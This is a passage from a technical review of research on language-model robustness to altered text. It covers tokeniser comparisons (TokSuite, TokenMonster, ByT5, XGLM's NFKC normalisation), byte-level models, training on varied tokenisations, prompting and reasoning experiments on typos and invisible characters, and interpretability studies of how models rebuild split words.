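The figure for diacritics combines Chinese questions in Pinyin with tone marks and Farsi questions with marks that writers normally leave out. Accuracy fell by 49% on Pinyin with tone marks and by 60% on Pinyin without them, which counts as romanisation. The tone marks therefore seem to help, and the damage comes from replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters. On the Farsi questions, the average drop was 41%, or about 60% of the accuracy above chance. The Farsi result supports Gorman and Pinter's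 claim that models cope badly with optional diacritics, at least for small base models. It doesn't show whether preprocessing had removed the marks from the training text or writers had seldom used them.

### TokenMonster and ByT5

TokenMonster, a tokeniser with 32,000 tokens built only from English text, had the lowest average drop, at 17%. The drops for the other 13 ranged from 22% to 27%. Most tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster treats them as the same word. It also looks ahead and revises its choice of tokens, and it limits how many token sequences can represent a word. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that these features give the model more consistent input when the spacing or capitals change.

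The TokenMonster model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%, so its accuracy had less room to fall. After a rough correction for guessing, its average drop is still the smallest, at 25% compared with 31% to 38% for the others.

ByT5's average drop was 22%. It did best on English spelling and grammar errors, probably because an error changes only a few bytes. A subword tokeniser may split the whole word differently. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser has a single token for *doctor* but splits the typo *doctro* into *doct* and *ro*.

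However, ByT5 was no better than average on optional diacritics and Unicode styling. A byte-level tokeniser always splits text into single bytes, so changes in how words are split cannot explain these losses. The losses must come from the unfamiliar characters themselves or from the extra bytes they add.

ByT5 uses 4.4 tokens for the average English word and 7.7 for the average Farsi one. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the ByT5 model saw only 100 gigabytes of text, while the XGLM model saw 477. To check whether this matters, the team retrained four other models on equal amounts of text. The average drop had been 22% for Comma and 26% for each of Llama-3.2, Qwen-3 and Gemma-2. After retraining, it was between 23% and 25% for all four.

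The team takes this as a sign that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. The loss of Comma's advantage also shows how unstable the middle of the ranking is. Chance alone produces differences of this size. Three models with Llama's tokeniser and different random starting weights had average drops of 24%, 26% and 27%, and their drops on diacritics ranged from 44% to 56%. With only 40 base questions per language, a single question shifts the score by 2.5 percentage points. TokenMonster's lead is probably real, but the order of the other 13 means little.

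### XGLM and the cost of NFKC

XGLM's tokeniser converts all text to NFKC before splitting it into tokens. This replaces circled and double-struck letters with ordinary ones, so the model receives almost the same question as it would without the styling. XGLM's performance dropped by 11% on Unicode styling, while the other models' dropped by 51% to 61%. XGLM's may still have dropped partly because NFKC doesn't always restore the original text. For instance, NFKC turns the single character ⒫ into the three characters "(p)".

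Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenisers differ in algorithm, vocabulary size, normalisation and source text at once, so they can rarely trace a result to one feature. For example, they cannot tell whether looking ahead explains TokenMonster's lead. XGLM is an exception because the team also tested styles that NFKC normalisation does not change, such as upside-down letters and hyphens between letters.

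| Average relative drop | XGLM | Other 13 tokenisers |
|---|---|---|
| Styles that NFKC removes | 9% | 58% to 67% |
| Styles that NFKC leaves | 53% | 40% to 49% |

XGLM goes from first place to last, which is strong evidence that normalisation causes its advantage.

The conversion cannot be undone. A model that never receives superscripts or circled letters cannot write them either. XGLM's tokeniser also reduces any run of spaces, tabs or line breaks to a single space, which suits program code poorly. The tokeniser removes unfamiliar characters before they reach the model, so the model itself is no better at handling them.

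### Larger models and longer training

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with Llama's tokeniser. The average drop was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. The team concludes that the tokeniser's design matters more than model size, training time or data.

Guessing hides some of the benefit of size, because accuracy on the unaltered questions was 78%, 87% and 93%, from the smallest model to the largest. After a rough correction for guessing, the three drops are 38%, 36% and 30%. Larger models handled noise much better, with the drop in English falling from 20% for the smallest to 9% for the largest. They did no better on Unicode styling, where the drops were 57%, 59% and 60%.

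Results for finished models are harder to reconcile with the team's conclusion. Qwen3-8B-Base has the same tokeniser as one of the 14 TokSuite models, and the two did about equally well on the unaltered questions (87% and 88%). But Qwen's average drop was 11%, while the TokSuite model's was 26%. Their drops on Unicode styling were 30% and 57%. Gemma-2-9B's average drop was 13%, half that of the TokSuite model with the same tokeniser. The finished models are larger and were trained for far longer on other data, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped. But the tokeniser doesn't set a limit on how robust a model can become.

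A small XGLM model was the most robust of the finished multilingual models by relative drop, which averaged 9%. But it got only half of the unaltered questions right, and exactly 25% in Farsi, the same as guessing.

TokSuite's own models have no instruction tuning, and its test is entirely multiple-choice. Among the finished models, instruction tuning made little consistent difference. The average drop was 17% for Gemma-2-2B and 15% for its tuned version, and 19% for both versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

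### Byte-level models

Processing every byte separately, as ByT5 does, is slow. Newer byte-level models use a small network to group the bytes into chunks and then run the main network on the chunks. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) chooses the chunk boundaries according to how hard the next byte is to predict. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) presents H-Net, which learns the boundaries during training.

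The H-Net study makes a well-controlled comparison with an ordinary token-based model. Both types learned from the same educational web pages with the same amount of computation, and neither trained on deliberately noisy text. The study tested them on HellaSwag, where a model chooses among four possible continuations, with the text changed in five different ways. The table shows accuracy for the larger pair of models and the share of its above-chance accuracy that each kept.

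| Change | Token model | H-Net | Token model keeps | H-Net keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 62.2% | | |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% | 55% | 99% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% | 9% | 51% |
| Deleted characters | 30.7% | 34.7% | 17% | 26% |
| Repeated characters | 28.5% | 33.0% | 11% | 22% |
| Spaces between letters | 31.6% | 31.1% | 20% | 16% |

H-Net's advantage is mostly in handling changes to letter case. Writing a word in capitals can make a subword tokeniser split it into quite different tokens, whereas in bytes each lowercase letter is always replaced by the same single byte. When characters are deleted, H-Net still loses about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy.

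The study also includes a byte-level model without chunks. When the text was altered, this model kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy on average, compared with 20% for a token model trained with the same amount of computation. But it was less accurate on clean text (40.5% against 54.5%), and both models scored about 31% on altered text.

Other recent designs show similar patterns. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that its byte-level model beats a token-based Llama on altered text and does particularly well on capitals and random case. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports that its model averages 29.0% across clean and altered HellaSwag, compared with 27.7% for a standard Transformer. The difference has little practical value because both figures are so close to the 25% expected from guessing.

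*H-Net++* (2025) tests a byte-level model for Persian on the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that is routine in Persian spelling but missing from mT5's vocabulary. With 40% of these characters corrupted, the byte-level model's accuracy stayed above 50%, while token-based models failed badly once more than 20% were corrupted. The paper also states that removing diacritics raised the error rate by 18% for its model and 31% for the alternative, but it doesn't show that experiment. In *TokSuite*, by contrast, inserting zero-width characters into Persian questions reduced the accuracy of ByT5, another byte-level model, by 32%, more than the average drop of 24%.

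TokSuite also tested an already trained one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer. Its average drop in accuracy was 21%, the same as Llama-3.2-1B's, and the two models had similar accuracy on the unaltered questions. Their training data differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows no sign of a general advantage for byte-level models.

Byte-level models have usually required training from scratch on trillions of bytes. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) converts finished token models instead. With about 125 billion bytes of training, byte-level versions of a Llama and a Qwen model kept more than 92% of the originals' scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. With this method, researchers need less training to build pairs of models that differ mainly in how they receive text.

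### Three ways to vary the tokens

A developer can also keep the tokeniser but vary how it splits each word during training, which directly tests the effect of exposure to variation.

BPE-dropout, a method from 2020, makes the tokeniser skip merges at random. In the earlier example, the tokeniser builds *low* by joining *l* to *o* and then *lo* to *w*. If it skips each merge with a probability of 10%, it skips the first one 10% of the time, leaving three letters. It makes the first merge but skips the second 9% of the time, leaving *lo* + *w*. The remaining 81% of the time, it produces *low* as usual. The developer sets only the probability, so the number of extra pieces depends on the merges each word needs.

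*StochasTok* (2025) proposes a method that works with any tokeniser because it operates on the tokeniser's output. The program picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same string. It then picks again from the new sequence. The number of attempted splits is α times the original number of tokens, so with α = 0.5, a text of 100 tokens gets up to 50 splits.

As Steger and colleagues point out, StochasTok cannot produce every tokenisation. To split *revolution* into *re* + *vol* + *ution*, it would first have to produce *revol* or *volution*, and neither is in the vocabulary. Among the tokenisations it can produce, it also produces some more often than others.

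Uniform sampling, the method described earlier for *cat*, avoids both problems by giving every tokenisation the same probability. However, it produces a great many short pieces, because it is roughly like tossing a coin at every gap between letters to decide whether to cut. Steger and colleagues therefore devised Uniform-K, which fixes the number of splits and samples uniformly from the tokenisations with that number.

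### Pre-training on varied tokens

Steger and colleagues pre-trained two versions of a very small model (50 million parameters), one on canonical tokens and one with StochasTok at α = 0.5. They tested both on benchmark questions in canonical and in split tokens. On several benchmarks, the scores were too close to chance to be very informative. The clearest result is on BLiMP, where a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair. With split tokens, the canonical model fell from 84.8% to 69.0%, losing 45% of its accuracy above chance. The StochasTok model fell from 83.0% to 80.4%, a loss of 8%.

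The StochasTok model was worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, was 53.1 on canonical text, compared with 29.8 for the canonical model. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model trained to predict unusual tokenisations has to assign them some probability. Steger and colleagues suggest varying the tokenisation of only the input during later fine-tuning and keeping the answers canonical.

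Practice with odd segmentations did not make the StochasTok model better overall at handling the odd text in TokSuite's altered questions. With canonical tokens, its overall accuracy was 36.2%, slightly below the canonical model's 37.5%. Its accuracy was higher in some categories and lower in others.

| TokSuite category | Canonical training | StochasTok training |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 58.5% | 41.5% |
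| Abbreviations | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Words with similar meanings | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Keyboard errors | 29.3% | 41.5% |
| Historical spelling | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Numbers spelled out | 26.7% | 46.7% |

The categories are too small to conclude that varied tokens help with misspellings and hurt with contractions. The fall for contractions is equivalent to seven questions out of 41, and the rise for historical spelling to three out of 20. Both models also scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the experiment provides no evidence of a general benefit for unusual text.

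When the testers also split the questions' tokens at random, the StochasTok model did score higher, 35.4% to 29.7%, so exposure helped with the kind of variation the model had trained on.

### Fine-tuning on varied tokens

Fine-tuning can add this robustness to a finished model. Steger and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles, such as which of four words ends in *o*. They used 10,000 puzzles, each in ten random tokenisations, and trained only a small set of added weights, leaving the original ones unchanged. They then tested the model on new puzzles, using both canonical and uniformly sampled tokenisations.

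| Tokens during fine-tuning | Accuracy on canonical tokens | Change on random tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, α = 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| Uniform-K, α = 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K, α = 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

With enough variation in training, the loss almost disappeared, and accuracy on canonical tokens didn't fall. Putting solved examples with varied tokens in the prompt helped much less.

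Random tokenisations measure the average case, so Steger and colleagues also searched for bad cases. Their search starts from the canonical tokens, tries all small changes to the segmentation, keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer, and repeats. The text of the puzzles stayed the same, but the canonically trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, far below guessing. The best model trained with Uniform-K still got 69.6% right.

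A further experiment tested StochasTok's two faults separately. Letting it produce more tokenisations made the model more resistant to the stronger versions of this search. Sampling more evenly from the tokenisations it could already produce had no significant effect. Which tokenisations can occur in training therefore seems to matter much more than how often each one does.

Spelling puzzles are a favourable case, because knowing the letters in each token directly helps to solve them. The training and test puzzles were also of the same kind and in the same language.

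### From English to other languages

In a harder test, Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on only 1,116 English science questions, then tested it on questions of the same type in all their languages. In some runs the model received 30 identical copies of each question. In others the copies were tokenised differently. Of every ten, one used the canonical tokenisation, one was split into single characters, and eight used random tokenisations of increasing length, up to three times the canonical number of tokens.

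| Fine-tuning | Canonical tokens | Random tokens | Characters | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| One canonical copy | 79.2% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 9.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

Training on English alone raised accuracy in the other languages, on both familiar and unfamiliar tokens. Most of the gain from varied tokenisation also appears with 30 identical copies, so most of it comes from more practice on the task. Varied copies added a further 0.6 points on canonical tokens, 1.1 on random tokens and 1.3 on characters. Ghosh and Jyothi nevertheless present varied tokenisation as an effective remedy for models' sensitivity to tokenisation.

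The relative drop was the same after training on varied copies as before it, even after correcting for guessing. The untuned model and the model trained on varied copies both lose 12% of their above-chance accuracy on random tokens, while the model trained on identical canonical copies loses 13%. Varied tokens thus seem to prevent fine-tuning from making the model slightly more dependent on canonical input, but they don't make it less dependent than it was before training.

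On the word puzzles, Steger and colleagues nearly eliminated a loss of 30 points, whereas here the loss rose from 6.5 points to 7.0. Their training set was about nine times as large, and their model began with a bigger weakness. Qwen3-8B was also already nearly insensitive to segmentation in English, so training on English questions may have taught it little about Basque or Hungarian tokens.

### Noise in the pre-training text

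Zhao and colleagues suggested that models handle realistic typos better than random ones because realistic typos occur in their training data. To test this directly, researchers would pre-train identical models on text with different amounts of misspelling and then give them misspelt questions. Few experiments vary the noise in the pre-training text while keeping the tokeniser fixed, and the closest one measures something other than performance on misspelt questions.

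Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, replaced a set share of training sequences with random tokens. In other runs they shuffled tokens or corrupted short stretches of text. They found that a brief first stage of training on artificial sequences reduces the harm such noise does to learning. With 15% noise, a one-billion-parameter model that had been through this stage needed 49% less natural text to predict clean text as well as a model that hadn't. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on noise is better at interpreting it, and sequences of random tokens are very different from typing errors.

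Adding noise at a later stage does seem to work. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, report that training on noisy text can make a model robust to a chosen kind of noise, such as missing words or wrong characters. They also compared eight encoders, models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Noise affected the encoders very differently at first, but after brief training with the same objective, noise degraded all of them at nearly the same rate. A model's training objective can therefore affect its robustness even if its architecture stays the same.

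The optimiser, which adjusts a model's weights during training, may also have an effect. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares optimisers by testing the resulting models on web text with four kinds of typo at five levels of severity. If its title is right, two models with the same tokeniser and training text can still differ in how well they handle typos.

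## Prompting experiments: zero-shot, few-shot and explicit instructions

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change the prompt. They can add worked examples, explain what is wrong with the text, ask the model to clean up the text first, or turn on a mode that makes it reason at length before answering.

### Adding more examples

In their typo experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models zero, one, three or five worked examples. The Gemma and Qwen models improved with up to three examples, but the gap between their scores on clean and mistyped questions hardly changed. The OLMo models, which learned mostly from English text, did not improve with examples and sometimes did worse.

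The examples had typos at the same rate as the question that followed, and only their answers were free of errors. The prompts therefore never included a corrected version of a misspelt question.

As with instruction tuning, the relative drop shrinks slightly when the clean score rises and the gap in points stays the same. Even by that measure, five examples do little to reduce the harm from typos.

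### Showing a model how to remove the noise

Zhuo and colleagues had much more success with invisible characters. In one condition, they told the model that the problem contained many meaningless invisible characters and asked it to remove them, understand the text and then answer. In another, they gave the model a worked example. The table shows accuracy on maths problems without thinking mode.

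| Model | Invisible characters per letter | No help | Instruction | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 10.0% | 16.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-30B also did poorly with heavier noise. Help raised its accuracy from 4.7% to at most 20.8% with two invisible characters per letter, and from 2.6% to at most 8.5% with three.

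Zhuo and colleagues had Qwen3-30B sort the replies by whether they contained a clean copy of the problem, to see what the instruction and the example changed. With one invisible character per letter, a third of Qwen's replies did not attempt a copy when it had neither. A correct copy appeared in 82% of replies with the instruction and 88% with the example.

Llama mostly failed to follow the instruction, and 73% of its replies still went straight to a solution. After the example, it attempted a copy in every reply, and about half of the copies were correct. When the copy was correct, the answer was also correct 80% of the time. Llama's 10% score without help therefore greatly understates how much of the text it could read.

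With three invisible characters per letter, the example led Qwen to attempt a copy in nearly every reply, but it could no longer copy accurately, and only 5.6% of the copies were correct.

The sorting was probably too lenient. When every word had typos, the sorting model classified 16% of Qwen's copies as correct, yet Qwen solved only 3% of those problems, compared with 94% of clean ones. Some of the "correct" copies must have changed a detail that mattered. Problems that are easy to read are also easier to copy and to solve, so copying and solving could be linked even if copying didn't help. There is better evidence that it helps, because accuracy rose when the prompt made models copy. For other kinds of noise, Zhuo and colleagues compared an instruction to rewrite the problem with an instruction not to. Rewriting helped when a few words had shuffled letters but not when there were many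 typos.

### Examples with unusual tokens

Steger and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the letter puzzles they also used for fine-tuning. They always gave it ten examples and changed only the tokenisation, using either canonical tokens or tokens split at random with StochasTok.

| Benchmark | Canonical question and examples | Split question, canonical examples | Split question and examples |
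|---|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles | 83.8% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 78.2% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 92.0% | 88.2% | 87.7% |
| General common sense (CSQA) | 68.4% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Continuations (HellaSwag) | 54.8% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 81.4% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Social common sense (SocialIQA) | 52.4% | 47.2% | 51.1% |

Split examples recovered most of the loss on the letter puzzles. The gains on the other tasks look small partly because splitting had lowered scores there by at most about five points. The examples recovered three quarters of the loss on SocialIQA and half on ARC, but almost none on COPA, CSQA and HellaSwag.

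Part of the gain on the puzzles may come from something other than robustness, because split examples also raised accuracy on puzzles in canonical tokens, from 83.8% to 86.4%. Short tokens reveal the letters needed to solve the puzzles, so the examples may have made spelling easier in general.

When Steger and colleagues sampled uniformly from all tokenisations, for both examples and questions, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 81.7% on the puzzles and by 0.8 to 4.7 points on the other six benchmarks. However, the same examples lowered accuracy on CSQA questions in canonical tokens from 68.3% to 62.3%. They suggest that models may need many more than ten examples to become robust this way.

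### What an example can teach

Examples do not always help, even when they show the unfamiliar form of the text. Zhao and colleagues' examples contained typos, but the loss from typos stayed the same.

Whether examples in the prompt help probably depends on how the text was changed. A model that learns to ignore invisible characters in one problem can ignore them in every word of the next. Typos follow no such rule, so an example containing *furioulsy* doesn't help with *Coorless*. A typo can also delete a letter, whereas invisible characters and unusual tokens leave every letter in place. And since typos are common on the web, a model may learn little from a few more in the prompt.

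This explanation fits all three experiments, but they also differ in models, tasks and numbers of examples. The explanation doesn't establish how much a corrected copy helps. A direct test would give a model the same mistyped examples with and without a corrected version of each question.

### Spelling rules for Tashlhiyt

Monir and Baou (2026), in *DATASHI*, tested prompts with examples on Tashlhiyt, an Amazigh (Berber) language with little written text and several million speakers in southern Morocco. Tashlhiyt has official spelling conventions, but most people improvise with Latin letters and digits. The standard spelling of "at that moment" is *ɣakud ann*, but people also write *ghakudan*, *gha kudan* or *rakudan*.

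Thirty-four native speakers translated English sentences into Tashlhiyt in their own spelling, and seven experts rewrote 1,500 of the translations in standard spelling. Five models attempted the same conversion. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, listed the permitted characters and explained the spelling rules, so the comparison shows what examples add to detailed instructions. The examples came from 30 other sentences that Monir and Baou chose for the variety of their spellings. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the experts' version.

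| Model | Rules only | Rules and examples | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8% | 35.5% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 43.1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 48.7% | 6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.2% | 54.7% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.4% | 56.8% | 10% |

Examples helped every model, but only modestly, and they didn't change the ranking. Claude with examples still made more errors than Gemini without them.

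Word error rates make the output look worse than it is, because one wrong letter makes a whole word count as an error and a misplaced space can make two words count. When given examples, Gemini wrote sentences of about eight words that needed an average of 3.65 single-character changes to match the experts' version. Monir and Baou don't report the error rate of the original spellings, so it is unclear how much the models improved them.

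Most of the remaining errors were in doubled consonants. Replacing the digit 7 with *ḥ* can be taught with a rule or an example. But when someone writes *ika* for *ikka*, or *kolo* for *kullu*, the model must have learned the word to add the missing consonant. A few dozen sentences can't supply that vocabulary, which would explain why the gains were small.

### Warnings, spell-checkers and rewriting

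Even if typos follow no rule that an example could teach, a prompt might still warn the model about them or ask it to correct them first. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both with Llama-3.1-8B in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They altered one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. They used 100 questions each from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). They report the share of the lost accuracy that each method recovered, which corresponds to the following scores.

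| Method | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 83% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Typos, no help | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Warning about typos | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Spell-checker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Model corrects the text first | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |

The warning lowered accuracy in all four tests, whereas Zhuo and colleagues' instruction about invisible characters raised it. A model can act on an instruction to delete certain characters, but a warning that some words may be misspelt doesn't identify those words or their correct spellings. With 100 questions per test, a change of a few points could be chance, although the 15-point fall on BoolQ is less likely to be.

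Asking the model to correct the text recovered half the loss on maths problems with wrong keys and had no effect on those with swaps. On BoolQ, the score fell to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. That can't be the whole reason, since guessing between yes and no gives about 50%. Such a low score suggests that many replies contained no usable answer, perhaps because the model corrected the passage and then stopped.

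When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was the corrector, accuracy recovered fully on BoolQ with wrong keys but did not improve in the other three tests, so a better corrector is not enough.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues let typos fall on numbers. This made some of the maths problems unsolvable with any prompt, because the text no longer contained the original quantity. A swap can turn 14 into 41, and neither a spell-checker nor a careful reader would notice, because 41 looks like any other number. Across four models, swaps that hit a number turned 77% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 33% when they hit only other words.

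### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before answering has a chance to work out the words and check whether its reading makes sense. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with and without thinking mode, giving it no other help.

| Text of the maths problem | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| 30% of words mistyped | 48.2% | 61.6% |
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6% | 81.5% |
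| All words shuffled | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| One invisible character per letter | 43.4% | 57.5% |
| Two per letter | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Three per letter | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Thinking helped considerably when 30% of the words were mistyped or shuffled and when the invisible noise was light, but not when every word was shuffled or when the invisible noise was heaviest. With one invisible character per letter, thinking helped less than the instruction to remove the noise (66.0%) or the single example (78.8%), both without thinking. Extra reasoning alone evidently doesn't make the model adopt the best procedure.

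Zhu and colleagues obtained the opposite result for typos with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are averages over BoolQ, GSM8K and two benchmarks of everyday reasoning.

| GPT-5.4 | Clean | Wrong keys | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| With high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Reasoning made no difference on clean text, but it increased the loss caused by wrong keys from 9.3 to 14.7 points and the loss caused by swaps from 5.0 to 8.7. The experiment used only 100 questions from each benchmark, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

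The two experiments used different models and tasks and damaged different parts of the text. Zhuo and colleagues altered only words made entirely of letters, so numbers written in digits stayed intact and the model could use them to interpret the rest. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a number could change with nothing in the text to reveal it, and even careful reasoning from a wrong number gives a wrong answer. This explains why reasoning might not help, but not why it would make answers worse.

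*AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of models that use tools such as search or booking systems, suggests a possible reason. In most of its settings, thinking models were less robust to noise than non-thinking ones. When reasoning, they often failed to filter out the noise and instead invented details that made the noise seem sensible. The noise in that test goes well beyond misspelling, so the results are only loosely comparable to those for GPT-5.4.

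Reasoning also affects models differently on the same text. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) inserted spaces inside words in legal documents and asked models to detect what was missing. Performance was worst when only some of the words were broken up. Reasoning improved GPT-5.2's results at every level of damage, but they were still worst when the damage was partial. Gemini 3.0 Flash mostly gained nothing from reasoning and sometimes did worse. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on letters such as recognising palindromes, likewise found that reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy with one worked example and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's.

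Reasoning can still be worthwhile on noisy text when the task requires it. Zhu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to work step by step raised its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%. With swapped letters, its accuracy fell to 70%, still far above the 42% it scored on clean problems without reasoning.

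## Evidence from inside the models

Zheng and colleagues found that a base Llama model could repeat a word split into single letters, even though it had been trained only on canonical tokens. The model might have worked with the separate letters throughout, or it might have reassembled the word first. Researchers have to examine what the model computes internally to find out which.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to the token's state. A feedforward network, made of many small units called neurons, then transforms each token's state separately. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state after the last layer.

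Researchers have suspected for some years that a language model's early layers join words the tokeniser has split, a process they call detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word split into *Libert* and *arian*.

### From letters back to words

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* tests whether the same thing happens when every letter is a separate token. Three instruction-tuned models answered multiple-choice questions in this form. At each layer, the team compared the hidden state at every letter with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary and recorded the five tokens that matched best. They then calculated a recovery score:

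recovery score = original tokens found among the guesses / all original tokens

The original tokens are the distinct tokens in the canonical tokenisation. If a question has ten such tokens and eight appear among the guesses, the score is 80%. The table gives the highest score at any layer and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when character tokens replace canonical ones.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B: recovery | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: recovery | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: recovery | Accuracy |
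|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 96.8% | −3.5 | 53.8% | −2.3 | 69.9% | −35.8 |
| ARC, hard | 96.6% | −4.0 | 55.4% | −4.0 | 71.2% | −33.8 |
| CSQA | 96.4% | −5.9 | 51.1% | −9.1 | 55.9% | −33.4 |
| OpenbookQA | 95.7% | −7.8 | 51.6% | −8.2 | 58.6% | −30.8 |

All three models therefore form representations of at least half the original tokens, even though they received none of them. The scoring is somewhat lenient, because a guess made at one end of a question can count for a word at the other end. When the team accepted only guesses made at the positions of a word's own letters, the scores fell slightly and the pattern stayed the same.

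The model might recover a word without ever using it, so the team tested what happened when they deleted the word. Starting at a chosen layer, they subtracted the part of each letter's hidden state that pointed in the direction of the word's output embedding. Accuracy dropped substantially when the deletion began in the early layers and hardly changed when it began in the late ones.

The deletion test has two weaknesses. The team identified words by their input embeddings but deleted them by their output embeddings, which are separate sets of numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. The test also needs a control that deletes the direction of an unrelated word, because any such deletion in the early layers might do as much harm.

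In another experiment, the team blocked attention among the letters of each word and left all other attention intact. Doing this in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models, and accuracy fell much more when the blocking began in an early layer than in a late one. Given "What is the capital of France?" in single letters, one model assigned "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. Blocking attention only among the letters of "France" reduced this to 18%, followed by Rome (17%), Berlin (12%) and Madrid (7%). These are all capital cities, which suggests that the model still processed the question as one about a capital but had largely lost the information about which country.

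### Recovery does not rank the models

In the table, Qwen recovers about half the tokens and loses 2 to 9 points of accuracy. Puzzlingly, Llama recovers more tokens but loses over 30 points.

Timing explains part of it. Only about a quarter of the tokens are recoverable in Llama's early layers, and most of the rest emerge in the middle and late layers. Deleting the early tokens did great damage, but deletions that began after the later tokens had emerged made little difference. A token that emerges late may not help the model work out the question, yet it raises the maximum score as much as an early one.

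Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B recovers words at about the same rate and in about the same layers as Qwen2.5-7B but loses far more accuracy. On the easier ARC questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, which is what guessing would give, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3 points. Within the Qwen family, earlier recovery does go with smaller losses. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 24.5 points on the same questions, and the 3-billion model lost 6.7. But larger models are better at many things, so this doesn't prove that better recovery causes the smaller loss.

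The score may also miss words that Qwen has recovered. It counted 86% of Qwen's two-character tokens as recovered but only 39% of those with five or more characters, which include most of the words that carry a question's meaning. A model that had lost so many of them should not answer 93% of the questions correctly, so Qwen probably represents many long words in a form that does not resemble their input embeddings. The recovery score is therefore useful for showing that a model rebuilds words but not for comparing how well different models do it.

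### The inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied words that the tokeniser always splits. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, an older model with 32 layers.

Researchers made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 English words, keeping pieces that usually end words at the end. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords using the hidden state of the last token. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. On the second-to-last token of longer words, it was only 61%. The model's state therefore changes when a word is complete, not just when pieces that often occur together appear.

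A word split into several tokens has no embedding of its own for comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of its last token and put it in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. Llama had never received such a state as input, but it wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases when the state came from around layers 5 to 7. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with the state from at least one layer. They conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary.

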